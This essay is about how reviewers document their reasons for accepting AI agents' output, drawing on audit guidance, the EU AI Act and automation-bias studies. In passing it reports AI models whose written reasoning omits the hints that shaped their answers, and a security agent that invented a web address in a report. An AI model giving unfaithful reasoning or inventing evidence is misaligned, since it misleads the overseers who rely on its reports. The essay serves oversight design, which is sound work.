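- The firm's methodology may not comply with auditing standards, even if the tool works and staff use it as instructed.

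All three could affect the chatbot test. The agent might misclassify answers, a manager might treat a pass for 50 testers as a pass for the public, or the company's rules might rely on a test too weak for the decision.

The FRC groups measures that reduce the risk of deficient output into four categories: system design, certification (testing a tool for a particular use before staff rely on it), staff education and governance, and human review and oversight. Doing more in one category can justify doing less in another. For example, reviews may be less extensive if a tool does well in testing and staff know how to use it. If staff write their own prompts, central testing is less informative about how the tool will perform, so the review may need to be more thorough.

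A reviewer should check that the output suits its purpose and is complete, accurate and consistent, both internally and with what they know about the client. The FRC warns about automation bias and suggests that the reviewer may form an independent view, such as their own list of risks to compare with the tool's. For agents, the guidance adds oversight at control points, where a person checks intermediate work or authorises the next step.

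Two examples of a hypothetical firm show how these choices affect what auditors write down:

| | Summary of board minutes | Selection of contracts |
|---|---|---|
| What the tool does | Summarises a client's board minutes and identifies the passages most relevant to the audit | Scores contracts for the risk that revenue is wrong and selects those above a threshold |
| What the auditor checks | Reads the minutes to confirm that the summary is complete and accurate | Considers whether the selection fits what they know about the client, then tests the selected contracts |
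| What goes on the audit file | That the auditor used the tool, how its output informed further work, and the conclusions about the minutes | That the auditor used the tool, why it was suitable, which contracts it selected, their risk indicators and the tests the auditor performed |

The firm can tolerate more mistakes in the summaries because an auditor also reads the minutes. Nobody checks the tool's contract scores one by one, so the firm relies more on its earlier testing there. A risky contract with a low score might go unnoticed. The guidance tells auditors to watch for signs of this, but general alertness is a poor way to catch rare faults. Testing a few randomly chosen contracts that the tool did not select would give more direct evidence, and the auditor could add the result to the file.

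In both examples the firm keeps the remaining documentation centrally. The FRC's earlier guidance, *AI in audit* (2025), divides documentation between a central record and the audit file. The central record covers how the tool works, how the firm tested it and what training is available to staff. The audit file covers the details specific to the job: the version, any changes to the settings, the data and prompts, why the team considered the tool suitable, and how it used the output. The more widely a firm uses a tool, the more it can document centrally. Lindqvist could likewise link to one description of the test agent instead of writing a new one for every report.

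Two parts of the FRC's advice need care when applied to agents. When a team runs a tool several times, the 2025 guidance lets it decide whether to document every run or only the last. For an analysis with many defensible choices, documenting only the last run could hide the kind of selection that Miao and colleagues found. The 2026 guidance suggests that a tool could include its chain of thought, the reasoning text a model produces before its answer, to help auditors interpret the output correctly. This may help, but the reasoning is still the model's own account, so it should not go in the field for independent evidence.

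The FRC's website also has a good example of a very short record. An AI tool converted the FRC's 2026 guidance from PDF into a web page. A notice at the top warns that no human has verified the conversion and directs readers to the original PDF, so they can see why leaving the conversion unchecked is tolerable.

### An owner and a checker

An audit firm and the partner in charge keep full responsibility for the quality of an audit, whatever tools they use, according to the factsheet for the FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance*. Other organisations may have to decide who is responsible. In *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, Helming and Marsh propose a procedure for politicians and officials who use chatbots to prepare decisions. They wrote it in June 2026 for AlgorithmWatch, which researches and campaigns on the effects of automated systems.

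Helming and Marsh are mainly concerned with framing. A chatbot asked for the best way to reduce traffic might recommend charging drivers because that is efficient, or improving public transport because that is fair. Neither answer contains a factual error for a reviewer to find. The procedure therefore applies whenever a chatbot could affect the goal, the options or the justification of a decision. It does not apply to simple jobs such as copying figures into a table, although someone should still check the figures.

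The team first names an owner, one person directly involved in the task who is responsible for what the team accepts from the chatbot, and a second person to check how the owner used the chatbot. The owner challenges the chatbot's answers, then keeps a short record of which parts of the work it shaped, which of its suggestions the team adopted or doubted, and how the team explored other reasonable framings of the problem that could have changed the outcome.

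To prevent rubber-stamping, the checker should require at least a minimal "trace" of the prompts, the checks and what changed as a result, and send the work back if the trace is missing. From time to time, the whole team looks through a sample of outputs and records for recurring problems, such as the same default framing or the same missing stakeholders.

The guidelines illustrate this with a fictional official, Alex, who has to write a brief on traffic. Alex lists the people affected and the main trade-offs before using a chatbot, and sends the list to the checker, Morgan. Morgan later praises the record but thinks the chatbot had too much influence on the initial shortlist. The example shows only how the procedure should work, but the early list addresses a weakness of written explanations. In Anthropic's trial, analysts' explanations rarely mentioned the agent, and a dated list would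 have shown which ideas they had before they saw its output.

The procedure would need some changes for agents, as Helming and Marsh acknowledge. A chatbot user's many prompts show much of how the work developed, but Lindqvist may have written only one prompt before the agent made dozens of choices alone. The trace would have to include the agent's log, or at least a list of the choices that could have changed the result. Because Lindqvist both asked for the test and accepted it, a separate checker, perhaps Brandt, should read the record before the trial starts.

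### What software teams already record

Many software teams keep architecture decision records. These are short documents, usually stored with the code, that describe a design choice, the situation that led to it and its consequences. When a team changes its mind, it writes a new record that supersedes the old one and leaves the old one readable. Teams could easily store acceptance records in the same place, but the two serve different purposes. A decision record might explain why an app stores pages for reuse, but not why a reviewer believed that the agent had built that feature correctly.

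*Everything but the Software* (Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin, 2026) describes a training project at Microsoft in which Servera Bondroit spent weeks working out requirements with agents and recording decisions. Agents also kept a log in which they could add entries but not change old ones. A coordinating agent then managed other agents that built the product. After five days, they had completed 47 of more than 180 issues and the automated checks were passing, but Servera Bondroit could not sign in to the application.

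The project had plenty of records, but a completed issue with passing checks is evidence only that one piece of work met its own tests. Servera Bondroit needed to know whether the application was ready for someone to try. Writing "this lets me start giving feedback" in the decision field would have made it obvious that someone had to sign in first. Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin propose a similar checkpoint, where a staff member signs in and completes a task before the agents start the next stage.

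Their later experiment also suggests why a record should include the conditions for reopening a decision. Agents built ten features in sequence and had to keep the tests from earlier stages unchanged. Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin think this probably helped preserve working features, but it also got in the way of a later one. They did not run the experiment without the fixed tests, so the size of either effect is unknown. Still, an accepted test can remain in place after the conditions that made it sensible have changed, and a note such as "revisit if other users need access" would help the next developer know when to question it.

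### Matching the length to the stakes

Lindqvist's record might take 15 minutes to write, on top of the review itself. A reviewer who wrote one for each of 50 outputs a day would need twelve and a half hours for the records. Writing two full records and spending 20 seconds on a one-line reason for each of the other 48 outputs would take 46 minutes, which is still about an eighth of a six-hour reviewing day.

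The audit standards also allow for different levels of detail. Under the PCAOB's standard, the auditor considers how risky the matter is, how much judgement it requires and how important the evidence is. The FRC's standard accepts that nobody can document every matter they considered, and auditors may leave out superseded drafts and preliminary notes. For agents' work, it also makes sense to consider how easily someone could undo the result:

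- For a small change that is easy to reverse, one specific line is enough, such as "Opened the page on a phone and a laptop, and the menu works on both".
- For ordinary work that other people will build on, the reviewer can add what they did not inspect, what independent evidence they have and what would reopen the decision.
- For a release, a payment, a deletion or a published finding, all ten fields are worth the time.

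An organisation should set these levels in advance, because a reviewer who decides afterwards how much to write may write the least when they have checked the least.

According to the FRC's standard, documentation written after the work is likely to be less accurate. Lindqvist should therefore finish the record before approving the report, and could write some of it before the test begins. If the record contains the decision and the 95% threshold before the test, nobody can quietly lower the threshold after seeing the result.

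### Reasons for accepting as well as rejecting

Many review processes require an explanation only when the reviewer rejects an output. Accepting therefore takes less work, which gives reviewers one more reason to do it. The organisation also gets no explanation for the decisions it most needs to understand, which are the mistaken acceptances. Suppose again that 20 of an agent's 1,000 outputs are faulty, and that the reviewer rejects ten of them and accepts everything else. The organisation would have explanations for the ten rejections but none for the 990 acceptances, which include the other ten faulty outputs.

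Requiring reasons only for acceptance would create the opposite problem, because a busy reviewer could send work back to avoid writing. Accepting work and sending it back should take about the same effort. A one-line reason is enough for most decisions of either kind, and the longer record can wait until the output is ready to take effect. Written reasons give the organisation information whether or not having to give them improves reviewers' judgement.

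### What software can fill in

Software can fill in several fields without taking the reviewer's time, including the version of the output, the agent and its settings, the number of runs, and the name and time. Under the 2025 FRC guidance, if a technical control limits staff to the latest approved version of a tool, the firm may document that control centrally instead of noting the version in each file.

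Software can record only part of what a reviewer inspected. It can list which files the reviewer opened and which they didn't, but the reviewer may have opened a file without reading it. Lindqvist still has to write down which answers were real refusals.

Reviewers should write their reasons for accepting an output themselves. An agent could draft a convincing record in seconds, but the reviewer would then be approving the agent's explanation of why its own work was good enough. Most analysts in Anthropic's trial repeated the agent's arguments even in explanations they wrote themselves. An agent can still help by listing what it did not test, which gives the reviewer something to investigate. The reviewer should then decide whether each gap is tolerable and, if it is, write down why.

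### What the EU's AI Act requires, and when

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on logging and human oversight, mostly for systems it classifies as high-risk. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, these include systems used in areas such as employment, education, essential services and law enforcement, and safety components in products such as medical devices. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk, but one that edits an internal app usually would not. Lindqvist's test agent probably would not be high-risk either, although the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models might apply to the chatbot.

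Three articles bear most directly on review:

- Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. As Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* sets out, the logs must make it possible to identify risks and to monitor how the system operates.
- Article 14 concerns human oversight. In the text reproduced by activeMind.legal, the overseer must be able to remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.
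- Article 26 applies to deployers, the organisations that use a system. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, they must give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

These articles do not require a reviewer to explain why they accepted an output. The Act is most specific about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. For those, *Article 12 record keeping* notes that the log must identify the people who verified the results. An organisation could therefore meet all its logging duties with only a log and an approval stamp, and no record of the reviewer's reasons.

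Written evidence could still help show that oversight is real. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns companies against relying on an organisation chart. It recommends evidence of who the reviewer is, what they have authority to decide, what should make them intervene, where they can escalate a problem, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

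None of the three articles applies yet. For the listed uses, such as employment, the duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. But an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July and postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason for the delay is that the technical standards were not ready. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the latest update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

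Other parts of the Act already apply, including the bans on certain practices, the rules for general-purpose models and most of the transparency duties. The existing duty closest to the reviewer's job concerns AI literacy, the knowledge staff need to use AI systems sensibly. It covers deployers in general, whether or not their agents are high-risk. Organisations used to have to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, but the Omnibus weakened this to taking measures to support its development. A company that teaches its reviewers about automation bias would be doing something the law already encourages.

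### What records cost

The FRC warns that excessive documentation can divert time from work that would do more for quality. Even a short record can create other problems, most obviously legal exposure. Lindqvist wrote that the test left out long conversations. If a tester later gets dangerous instructions in a long conversation, a lawyer could use that sentence to show that the company knew about the gap. The PCAOB's list of people who might read an audit file includes inspectors, a successor auditor and advisers to a party in an acquisition. A reviewer thinking of such readers may prefer to write something vague.

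Having no record is also risky. If a US audit file lacks evidence that the auditors did a piece of work, they must prove it with other persuasive evidence, and their spoken explanation alone is not enough. A record made at the time can also help the company. Lindqvist's, for example, shows that someone considered the gap and arranged for staff to read flagged conversations. Whether a record does more to help or harm the company will depend on the facts and the law. Reviewers can reduce the risk by recording only what they checked, found and decided, without speculating about who might be to blame.

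Naming the reviewer in the record can also lead people to blame the wrong person, as Green warned about human oversight in general. If a manager gave Lindqvist seven minutes, a record with only Lindqvist's name omits the manager's part in the decision. Adding a line with the time available and who set the deadline would show it.

Automatic records of what reviewers open, and for how long, are also a way to monitor staff. If managers rank reviewers by time spent on each file, reviewers can leave files open while they do something else, which makes the data a poor measure of inspection. From December 2027, Article 26 will require employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system that affects them at work. This requirement will not cover most ordinary logging of reviewers, but an organisation can still tell its reviewers about the logging and use the data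 only to investigate escaped errors, not to rate individuals.

Finally, people can fill in a form without thinking about it. Like Bainbridge's plant operators copying numbers into a log, a reviewer can paste "checked sample, no issues" into every record. Compulsory fields encourage this, so a reviewer should be free to write "not considered" when that is true. A manager can look for empty records by reading each one next to a different output. A record is empty if it would fit both outputs, as "Reviewed, looks good" would and a sentence about 100 refusals from build 412 would not.

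## Whether writing down reasons improves the review

Asking reviewers for written reasons might make them check more carefully, and it might help other people understand why they accepted the work. Either can happen without the other. Lindqvist might read 100 answers instead of ten because a colleague is going to ask about them, then explain the decision with an argument taken from the agent's summary. The requirement would have improved the check, but the explanation would be misleading. Another reviewer might write "I had four minutes and it looked fine", which explains the decision truthfully even though the review was poor.

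### Experiments on accountability

Psychologists have mostly studied the effect on checking under the name of accountability, the expectation of having to explain one's decisions to someone else. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether accountability reduces automation bias. Participants flew simulated flights on a computer with an automated aid, and some had to justify their strategies and results, according to Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*. Those who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission and performed better overall.

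In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes a related experiment that gives an idea of how common these errors are without such pressure. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The aid missed six of 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six events it missed, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the researchers had told them that the gauges and map were always right.

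Accountability reduced both kinds of error, which suggests that it improved checking and didn't just make participants more willing to object. Participants who only became more distrustful of the aid would follow fewer wrong instructions, but they would not notice more of the events it failed to announce, because that requires looking at the gauges.

*Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) found only two published studies that had tested this with automation, and both reported fewer errors. One was the flight experiment. The other, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, had 52 students do a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time.

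Results with professionals are less encouraging. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave airline-style flight scenarios to pilots trained on highly automated cockpits. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance, but the pilots differed in how accountable they felt. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, which covers students and commercial pilots, reports that those who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to verify it and made fewer errors.

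Pilots already work in a profession that investigates mistakes, so one more demand for accountability may have added little. Personality could also explain the link between feeling accountable and checking instruments, since conscientious people may do both. If so, requiring written reasons will do little for reviewers who already take the job seriously, and it may not change how the others review.

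Simply telling people that they are responsible seems even weaker. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, had people choose job applicants with the help of an AI system's recommendations. Some received only general information, some also learned that the system could make errors, and some were told that the decision was their responsibility. The warning about errors increased checking on some measures but didn't lead to objectively better choices. The message about responsibility improved neither checking nor choices.

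Wilkins distinguishes responsibility, which is an obligation, from accountability, which is a readiness to explain oneself. A reviewer can tick a box marked "I take responsibility for this output" without preparing to explain anything. But if they expect a colleague to ask which pages they tested, they have a reason to test some pages.

### When a demand for reasons backfires

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews the wider research on when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. Accountability works best when people know, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain how they reached their decision to an audience whose view they don't know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy and has a legitimate reason to ask.

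This happens because people prepare for the conversation they expect. If they don't know what the audience thinks, they have to anticipate different kinds of objections, and may find a valid one. If they know the audience's view, they can save effort by agreeing with it. If they have already committed to a decision, the easiest way to prepare is to collect arguments for it.

*Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers' chapter on intelligence analysts, lists both good and bad effects of accountability found in experiments. Accountability has made people's probability estimates more accurate and drawn their attention to evidence against their own hypotheses. It has also made people defensive, more willing to keep investing in a failing course of action, and more easily distracted by evidence of little value. *Do the Right Thing* found, in an experiment with staff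 of several advertising agencies, that accountability could lead them to emphasise information acceptable to the people they answered to instead of the most accurate information.

Reviewers often write for a manager who has already announced the release date. They know the manager wants them to accept the work, so requiring reasons may only produce better arguments for accepting it. As Wilkins notes, an unknown audience is unusual in real workplaces. An organisation could come closer to one by choosing the reader of each record at random from colleagues who have no stake in the release and have not discussed it.

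It also matters whether the reader asks if errors escaped (outcome accountability) or how the reviewer checked (process accountability). Tetlock and Mellers describe how managers at the food company Heinz, whose bonuses depended on earnings rising every year, changed the timing of shipments and paid in advance for services to get the figures they needed. Reviewers judged on escaped errors could similarly argue that a fault was minor or that nobody could have foreseen it. An escaped error may also take months to appear, so the result gives the reviewer little guidance.

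Process accountability avoids these problems but can become a ritual in which people put their effort into looking rigorous. A long record with many headings may impress a manager even if the check it describes could not have found the fault. Tetlock and Mellers argue that some attention to outcomes can counter this, and that organisations should test accountability schemes in controlled field trials before relying on them.

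More pressure may also only change which errors people make. A reviewer who fears blame for accepting faulty work can reject anything doubtful, and one who fears blame for delays can accept it, without either getting better at telling sound work from faulty work.

### Writing before, during and after the check

A reviewer could write down reasons at three points, and each would work differently. Take the agent that sped up an app by storing pages for reuse and reported load times only for repeat visits.

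Before opening the agent's work, the reviewer could write, "First and repeat visits should both load in under a second, and an edited page should show the edit at once." This settles what "faster" means before the reviewer reads the agent's summary, and it gives them two tests that the summary does not mention. A 1983 experiment by Tetlock, which Wilkins describes, offers some indirect support. People who expected to justify their judgement gave less weight to the information they received first, and an agent's summary can sway a reviewer by coming first. However, the reviewer may anchor on their own first idea instead, or abandon it as soon as the agent disagrees.

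Writing during the check can change what the reviewer does next. A reviewer who has to enter the load time for a first visit must either measure it or leave the field empty, and an empty field is a reminder that the check is unfinished. This works only if the agent's summary doesn't already contain the answer. If the field is labelled just "load time", the reviewer can copy 0.4 seconds from the summary without learning anything.

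Writing an explanation after accepting the work doesn't improve the review unless the reviewer knew in advance that they would have to write one. Reviewers who expect to explain their decision may look more carefully from the start, so telling them in advance can matter more than when they write the explanation. If the request is a surprise, the reviewer already has a decision to defend. Occasionally, though, a reviewer who tries to write a reason will find they have none and reopen the file, which is possible only if the output hasn't taken effect yet.

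### Thinking first: an early success and a failed trial

Researchers have tested early judgement more directly than the other two. They call it cognitive forcing because it makes people think about a case before they can rely on the machine's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several such designs, including one that asked people for an initial decision before showing them the AI's recommendation. Compared with simply showing the recommendation and an explanation, these designs reduced overreliance on the AI, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

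In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) then tested the idea on a system that was breaking down. Their 48 participants, whom they describe as physicians, included 18 final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. The researchers said the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had set its recommendations by hand. Its recommendations were right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

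Half of the participants, chosen at random, saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The others first listened to the recording, classified it themselves and rated their confidence. They then saw the recommendation, could listen again, and gave a final answer. Their first answers also showed how well people did without help.

Those unaided answers did not get significantly worse over the four blocks, but the final answers did. Across both groups, their accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, when the AI was mostly right, participants did worse than the AI. From the second block onwards, they did better than the failing AI but worse than people working alone.

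Forming a view before seeing the AI's answer gave no overall advantage. In the last block, where the AI was wrong about every recording, people who formed a view first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. There were only two possible answers, so every mistake meant accepting the AI's wrong answer, and the miss rates were 48% and 35%.

The evidence that thinking first did harm is weaker than those figures suggest. The difference is little more than one recording in ten, and individual scores varied widely. A rough calculation from the published averages and spread gives a 95% confidence interval from about 2 points better to 27 points worse for those who thought first. The pattern across all four blocks, however, did differ significantly between the groups. The safer conclusion is that thinking first failed to protect people from the malfunction,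 rather than that it made them more vulnerable.

### Why the results may differ

The participants had good reason to defer to the AI, given what the researchers had told them. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time and believes that the AI is right 96% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the chance that the AI is right is:

(0.96 × 0.2) / (0.96 × 0.2 + 0.04 × 0.8) ≈ 0.86

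A physician who trusted that figure should usually have switched. An independent opinion did not help, because the participants could not reliably settle the disagreement. They could replay the same recording, but nobody told them which answers were correct.

Schlicker and colleagues tentatively offer a related explanation. As the AI got worse, people who had answered first lost confidence in their first answers sooner than participants lost trust in the AI, even though those answers were as good as before. Repeated disagreement with a supposedly excellent system may have made them doubt themselves. If so, asking people to answer first could have made the disagreement more noticeable without making it more informative.

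In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, to give participants a further sign that something was wrong. They can't tell how much of the result came from this mismatch and how much from the AI's errors. The experiments also measured different things. Buçinca and colleagues studied overreliance on AI advice, whereas the main result of the heart-sound trial is overall accuracy while a system fails, which also depends on how well people do the task themselves.

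A code reviewer often has better ways to resolve a disagreement than a physician with one recording. If the reviewer expected first visits to take under a second and the agent reports 0.4 seconds, the reviewer can clear the stored pages and time a first visit. A useful early note should therefore describe a test the reviewer can run, because a guess that the work will be good or bad only leaves the reviewer with two opinions and no way to choose between them.

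Reviewers' first judgements can also help show that an AI has become less reliable, even if they don't improve the reviewers' decisions. Under the same assumptions as before, a physician who is right 80% of the time would disagree with the AI on 26% of the recordings when it is 90% accurate, 44% when it is 60% accurate and 80% when it is always wrong. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked about changes. Plotting the disagreements over time could have revealed the problem sooner. An organisation can do this if it saves reviewers' first judgements before they revise them.

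### Whether the written reasons are the real ones

Even a reviewer who wants to be honest may not know why they accepted an output. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes a study that asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but they explained their choice by talking about the quality of the stockings. None of them mentioned the pair's position, and nearly all denied that it had affected their choice when the researchers suggested it.

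People can be right about their reasons. Someone who rejects a change because the program crashed can usually say so. They are more likely to be wrong when they were influenced by something they don't consider a reason, such as the order of the options, the fluency of a summary or how close it is to the end of the working day, and these are the influences an organisation would most like to find.

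The automation experiments found similar discrepancies. Students in Skitka's flight task estimated that the aid gave correct instructions about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, yet they followed most of its wrong instructions. In the heart-sound trial, participants' average trust in the system fell, although most never reported noticing that it had become less reliable. Similarly, the analysts in Anthropic's trial often repeated the agent's arguments but seldom mentioned the agent.

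Written reasons can still be useful if readers treat them as a justification for the decision and not as a history of the reviewer's thinking. "The server's log shows that build 412 answered the requests" supports the decision whether or not it convinced Lindqvist, and a colleague can check it against the log. A colleague has no such way to check "I was not influenced by the agent's summary". An investigation into why a fault got through review should therefore rely more on what reviewers opened, tested and wrote beforehand than on what they say persuaded them.

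### What security analysts kept and what they deleted

A study of a security operations centre shows how an agent's reasoning can end up in a record with a different judgement. Analysts there examine automatic alerts about an organisation's network, decide whether each one is a real attack, and write a report to close the ticket. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that the researchers built for this work at a university. The agent looked up evidence and drafted a report with a verdict and a recommendation. Six experienced analysts used it on 108 tickets, and the researchers compared each draft with the report the analyst filed.

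| Part of the agent's draft | Tickets on which the analyst kept it |
|---|---|
| Some or all of the text | 98 (91%) |
| The verdict (benign, uncertain or malicious) | 72 (67%) |
| The recommended action | 74 (69%) |

On 34 tickets, the analysts removed the action the agent recommended, often while keeping nearly all of its analysis. They tended to keep a draft almost whole or write their own. Of the final reports, 59 shared at least 95% of their text with the draft, and 28 shared less than 75%. Someone who read only the final report would struggle to tell which sentences expressed the analyst's own thinking.

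On 26 tickets, analysts deleted the agent's statement that it was uncertain, and they may often have been right to do so. Many of the alerts the agent called uncertain concerned a service that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. That can look suspicious, but the analysts knew that university students often run such services on their own devices, which was information the agent lacked.

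An analyst's local knowledge can settle the verdict without appearing in the report. If the analyst deletes "uncertain" and adds nothing, a later reader sees a confident conclusion above evidence too weak to support it. Adding a sentence such as "students here often use this service, and nothing else about the device was unusual" would show the reader what resolved the doubt, and would let someone reopen the ticket if the same alert later came from a payroll computer.

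We can't tell from the study how often the deletions were mistakes, because no independent analyst reworked the tickets. The analysts also chose which tickets to give the agent, and three of them handled 100 of the 108. In all seven cases of outright disagreement, the agent had called an alert malicious and the analyst closed it as benign. Banstola and colleagues considered one a clear error by the agent and the other six matters of judgement. Dismissing an alert saves the analyst work, so checking the tickets they downgraded would be particularly informative.

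### Records that the agent drafts

If the agent drafts the record, its explanation can have the same defect as a person's. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Newer models may have different rates, but a clear chain of reasons doesn't prove that the model used them.

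The security agent's drafts included two mistakes. One alert linked to an example of malicious software as background, and the agent wrote as though that software had been found on the computer in question, even though its own draft noted that it had found no sign of the program running there. In another draft, the agent named a suspicious web address that appeared neither in the alert nor in any search result. Nothing in the draft distinguished the invented address from the real ones, and the analyst discovered the mistake by asking where the address had come from.

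Banstola and colleagues had the software take a screenshot of each source the agent consulted, so analysts could confirm a claim in the draft without repeating the search. The language model could still write a false sentence about a page, but it could not produce the screenshot. Analysts used the agent on only three tickets in the four weeks before this change and on 105 in the two months after it. They kept at least some of the screenshots in 90% of the later reports. Other improvements and growing familiarity may explain part of the increase, and heavier use does not show that analysts checked the drafts better.

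A screenshot can't show whether the agent checked the right thing, though. In the project described by Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin, screenshots of every passing check would not have shown that the owner couldn't sign in to the application.

Software can attach such screenshots to an acceptance record, but the reviewer should still write the reasons. If the reviewer changes the agent's verdict or removes a warning, the original should stay visible beside the new version. Otherwise readers won't see that the agent and the reviewer reached different conclusions.

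### The form of record the evidence favours

The research gives most support to a short record that the reviewer begins before reading the agent's account and completes during the check, knowing that an impartial colleague may ask about it. For the faster app, it could be this brief:

- **Before opening the work:** "First and repeat visits should load in under a second. Edits should appear at once."
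- **During the check:** "Repeat visit 0.4 seconds, first visit 2 seconds, timings attached. Have not tested edits."
- **Decision:** "Send back, because first visits are no faster."

If the reviewer had only confirmed the agent's figure of 0.4 seconds, they would have found nothing wrong. The first line made them look for a second figure. A long essay written after acceptance would take more time and be less likely to change the decision, although a brief explanation at that point can still help whoever maintains the app.

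This recommendation combines results from different settings. The accountability experiments involved students and pilots using simpler automation, and participants in the heart-sound trial had to give a classification and a confidence rating, not written reasons. The security study observed what analysts did with an agent's drafts but did not vary what they had to write. None of these studies randomly assigned reviewers of an agent's work to either give reasons or not, then counted the faults they accepted.

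A fairly simple experiment could test whether writing down reasons improves the review. Three groups of reviewers would examine the same mixture of sound and faulty outputs. One group would only click "accept" or "reject", another would also write requirements beforehand, and the third would also explain each decision afterwards. The researchers would compare missed faults, wrongly rejected outputs and time spent. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the miss rate from 50% to 40%, each group would need to judge about 390 faulty outputs, or more if each reviewer judges several.

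The experiment should also test the same reviewers again after several months to show whether the benefit lasts once the form has become routine. Wilkins notes that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability persist, and a reviewer who writes thoughtful requirements in the first week may be pasting them from an old record by the tenth.

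## Giving someone the job of challenging the result

A reviewer who writes down requirements before opening an agent's work can still miss an important one. Someone else might think of it, as Brandt did when he or she suggested that the chatbot in Lindqvist's test had already seen the requests during training. But nobody had asked Brandt to look for problems. An organisation that doesn't want to depend on luck can appoint a challenger, a person or system whose job is to look for reasons to reject an output.

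### Five forms of the role

Organisations can set up the job in several ways. The table sketches a workable version of each, using the chatbot report as the example.

| Challenger | Receives | Must produce | Can block | Goes in the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate, who argues for rejection whatever they personally think | The report, the evidence and Lindqvist's reasons for accepting it | The strongest case against starting the trial | Approval, until Lindqvist has answered the case | The case, labelled as assigned, with Lindqvist's answer beside it |
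| Blind second reviewer | The original request, the report and the evidence, but not Lindqvist's verdict | A separate verdict with reasons | The trial, until the two reviewers settle any disagreement | Both verdicts as first written, and how the reviewers settled the matter |
| Rotating sceptic, a team member who holds the job for a week or a month | Every high-stakes output from that period | Specific doubts, each with a test that could settle it | A release, for a fixed time such as one working day | Each doubt, the test result and who held the role |
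| Outside reviewer | The full acceptance record and the agent's log | An opinion on whether the evidence supports the decision | The release, if a contract or rule grants that power | The opinion, unedited, and the manager's reply |
| AI challenger | The request, the output and a safe place to run it, but not the agent's summary | Suspected faults, with a way to reproduce each one | Approval, until a person has dealt with each serious finding | Every finding, and a person's reason for each one dismissed |

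An objection in the record is of little use without an answer. "Noted" doesn't count as one, because the reader can't tell whether anyone looked into the problem. Lindqvist's 40 new requests to the chatbot did answer Brandt, though only partly.

None of these challengers should be able to block an output forever, since that would make them the reviewer. If the two sides still disagree when the delay ends, a named manager can decide and write down why.

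### Why the challenger should not gain from approval

Reviewers often bear the whole burden of rejecting work but only a little of the loss when an error gets through. A challenger whose bonus depends on the release date has the same incentive to keep quiet, so appointing one would add another approval but little scrutiny. The challenger should be someone who didn't promise the release date or write the agent's instructions, and who doesn't report to anyone who did.

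Some people in banking already see incentives as a problem. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* describes a survey of 230 US bank professionals by Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software and services. Asked which human factor posed the greatest risk to their AI safety framework, 34% chose automation bias and 27% chose misaligned incentives. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at the company, links the two, saying that employees whose pay rewards speed will probably defer to the AI.

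Paying challengers for each objection would encourage them to object to everything, and colleagues would soon stop reading the objections. It is better to pay challengers the same whether or not they object, and to judge them on whether their objections turn out to be right.

The people with the least stake in a release often know the least about the product, so they may raise doubts that the team settled months ago. An outside reviewer needs a fuller record than a colleague would, and perhaps someone on the team who can answer questions without arguing for approval.

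### What two reviewers miss between them

Suppose one careful reviewer misses 30% of faulty outputs. If a second reviewer is equally careful and their misses are independent, both will miss the same fault 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). But each may relax because the other is there. If each then misses 60%, both will miss the same fault 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), which is worse than one careful reviewer alone. The pair does better than one careful reviewer only if each misses less than about 55%.

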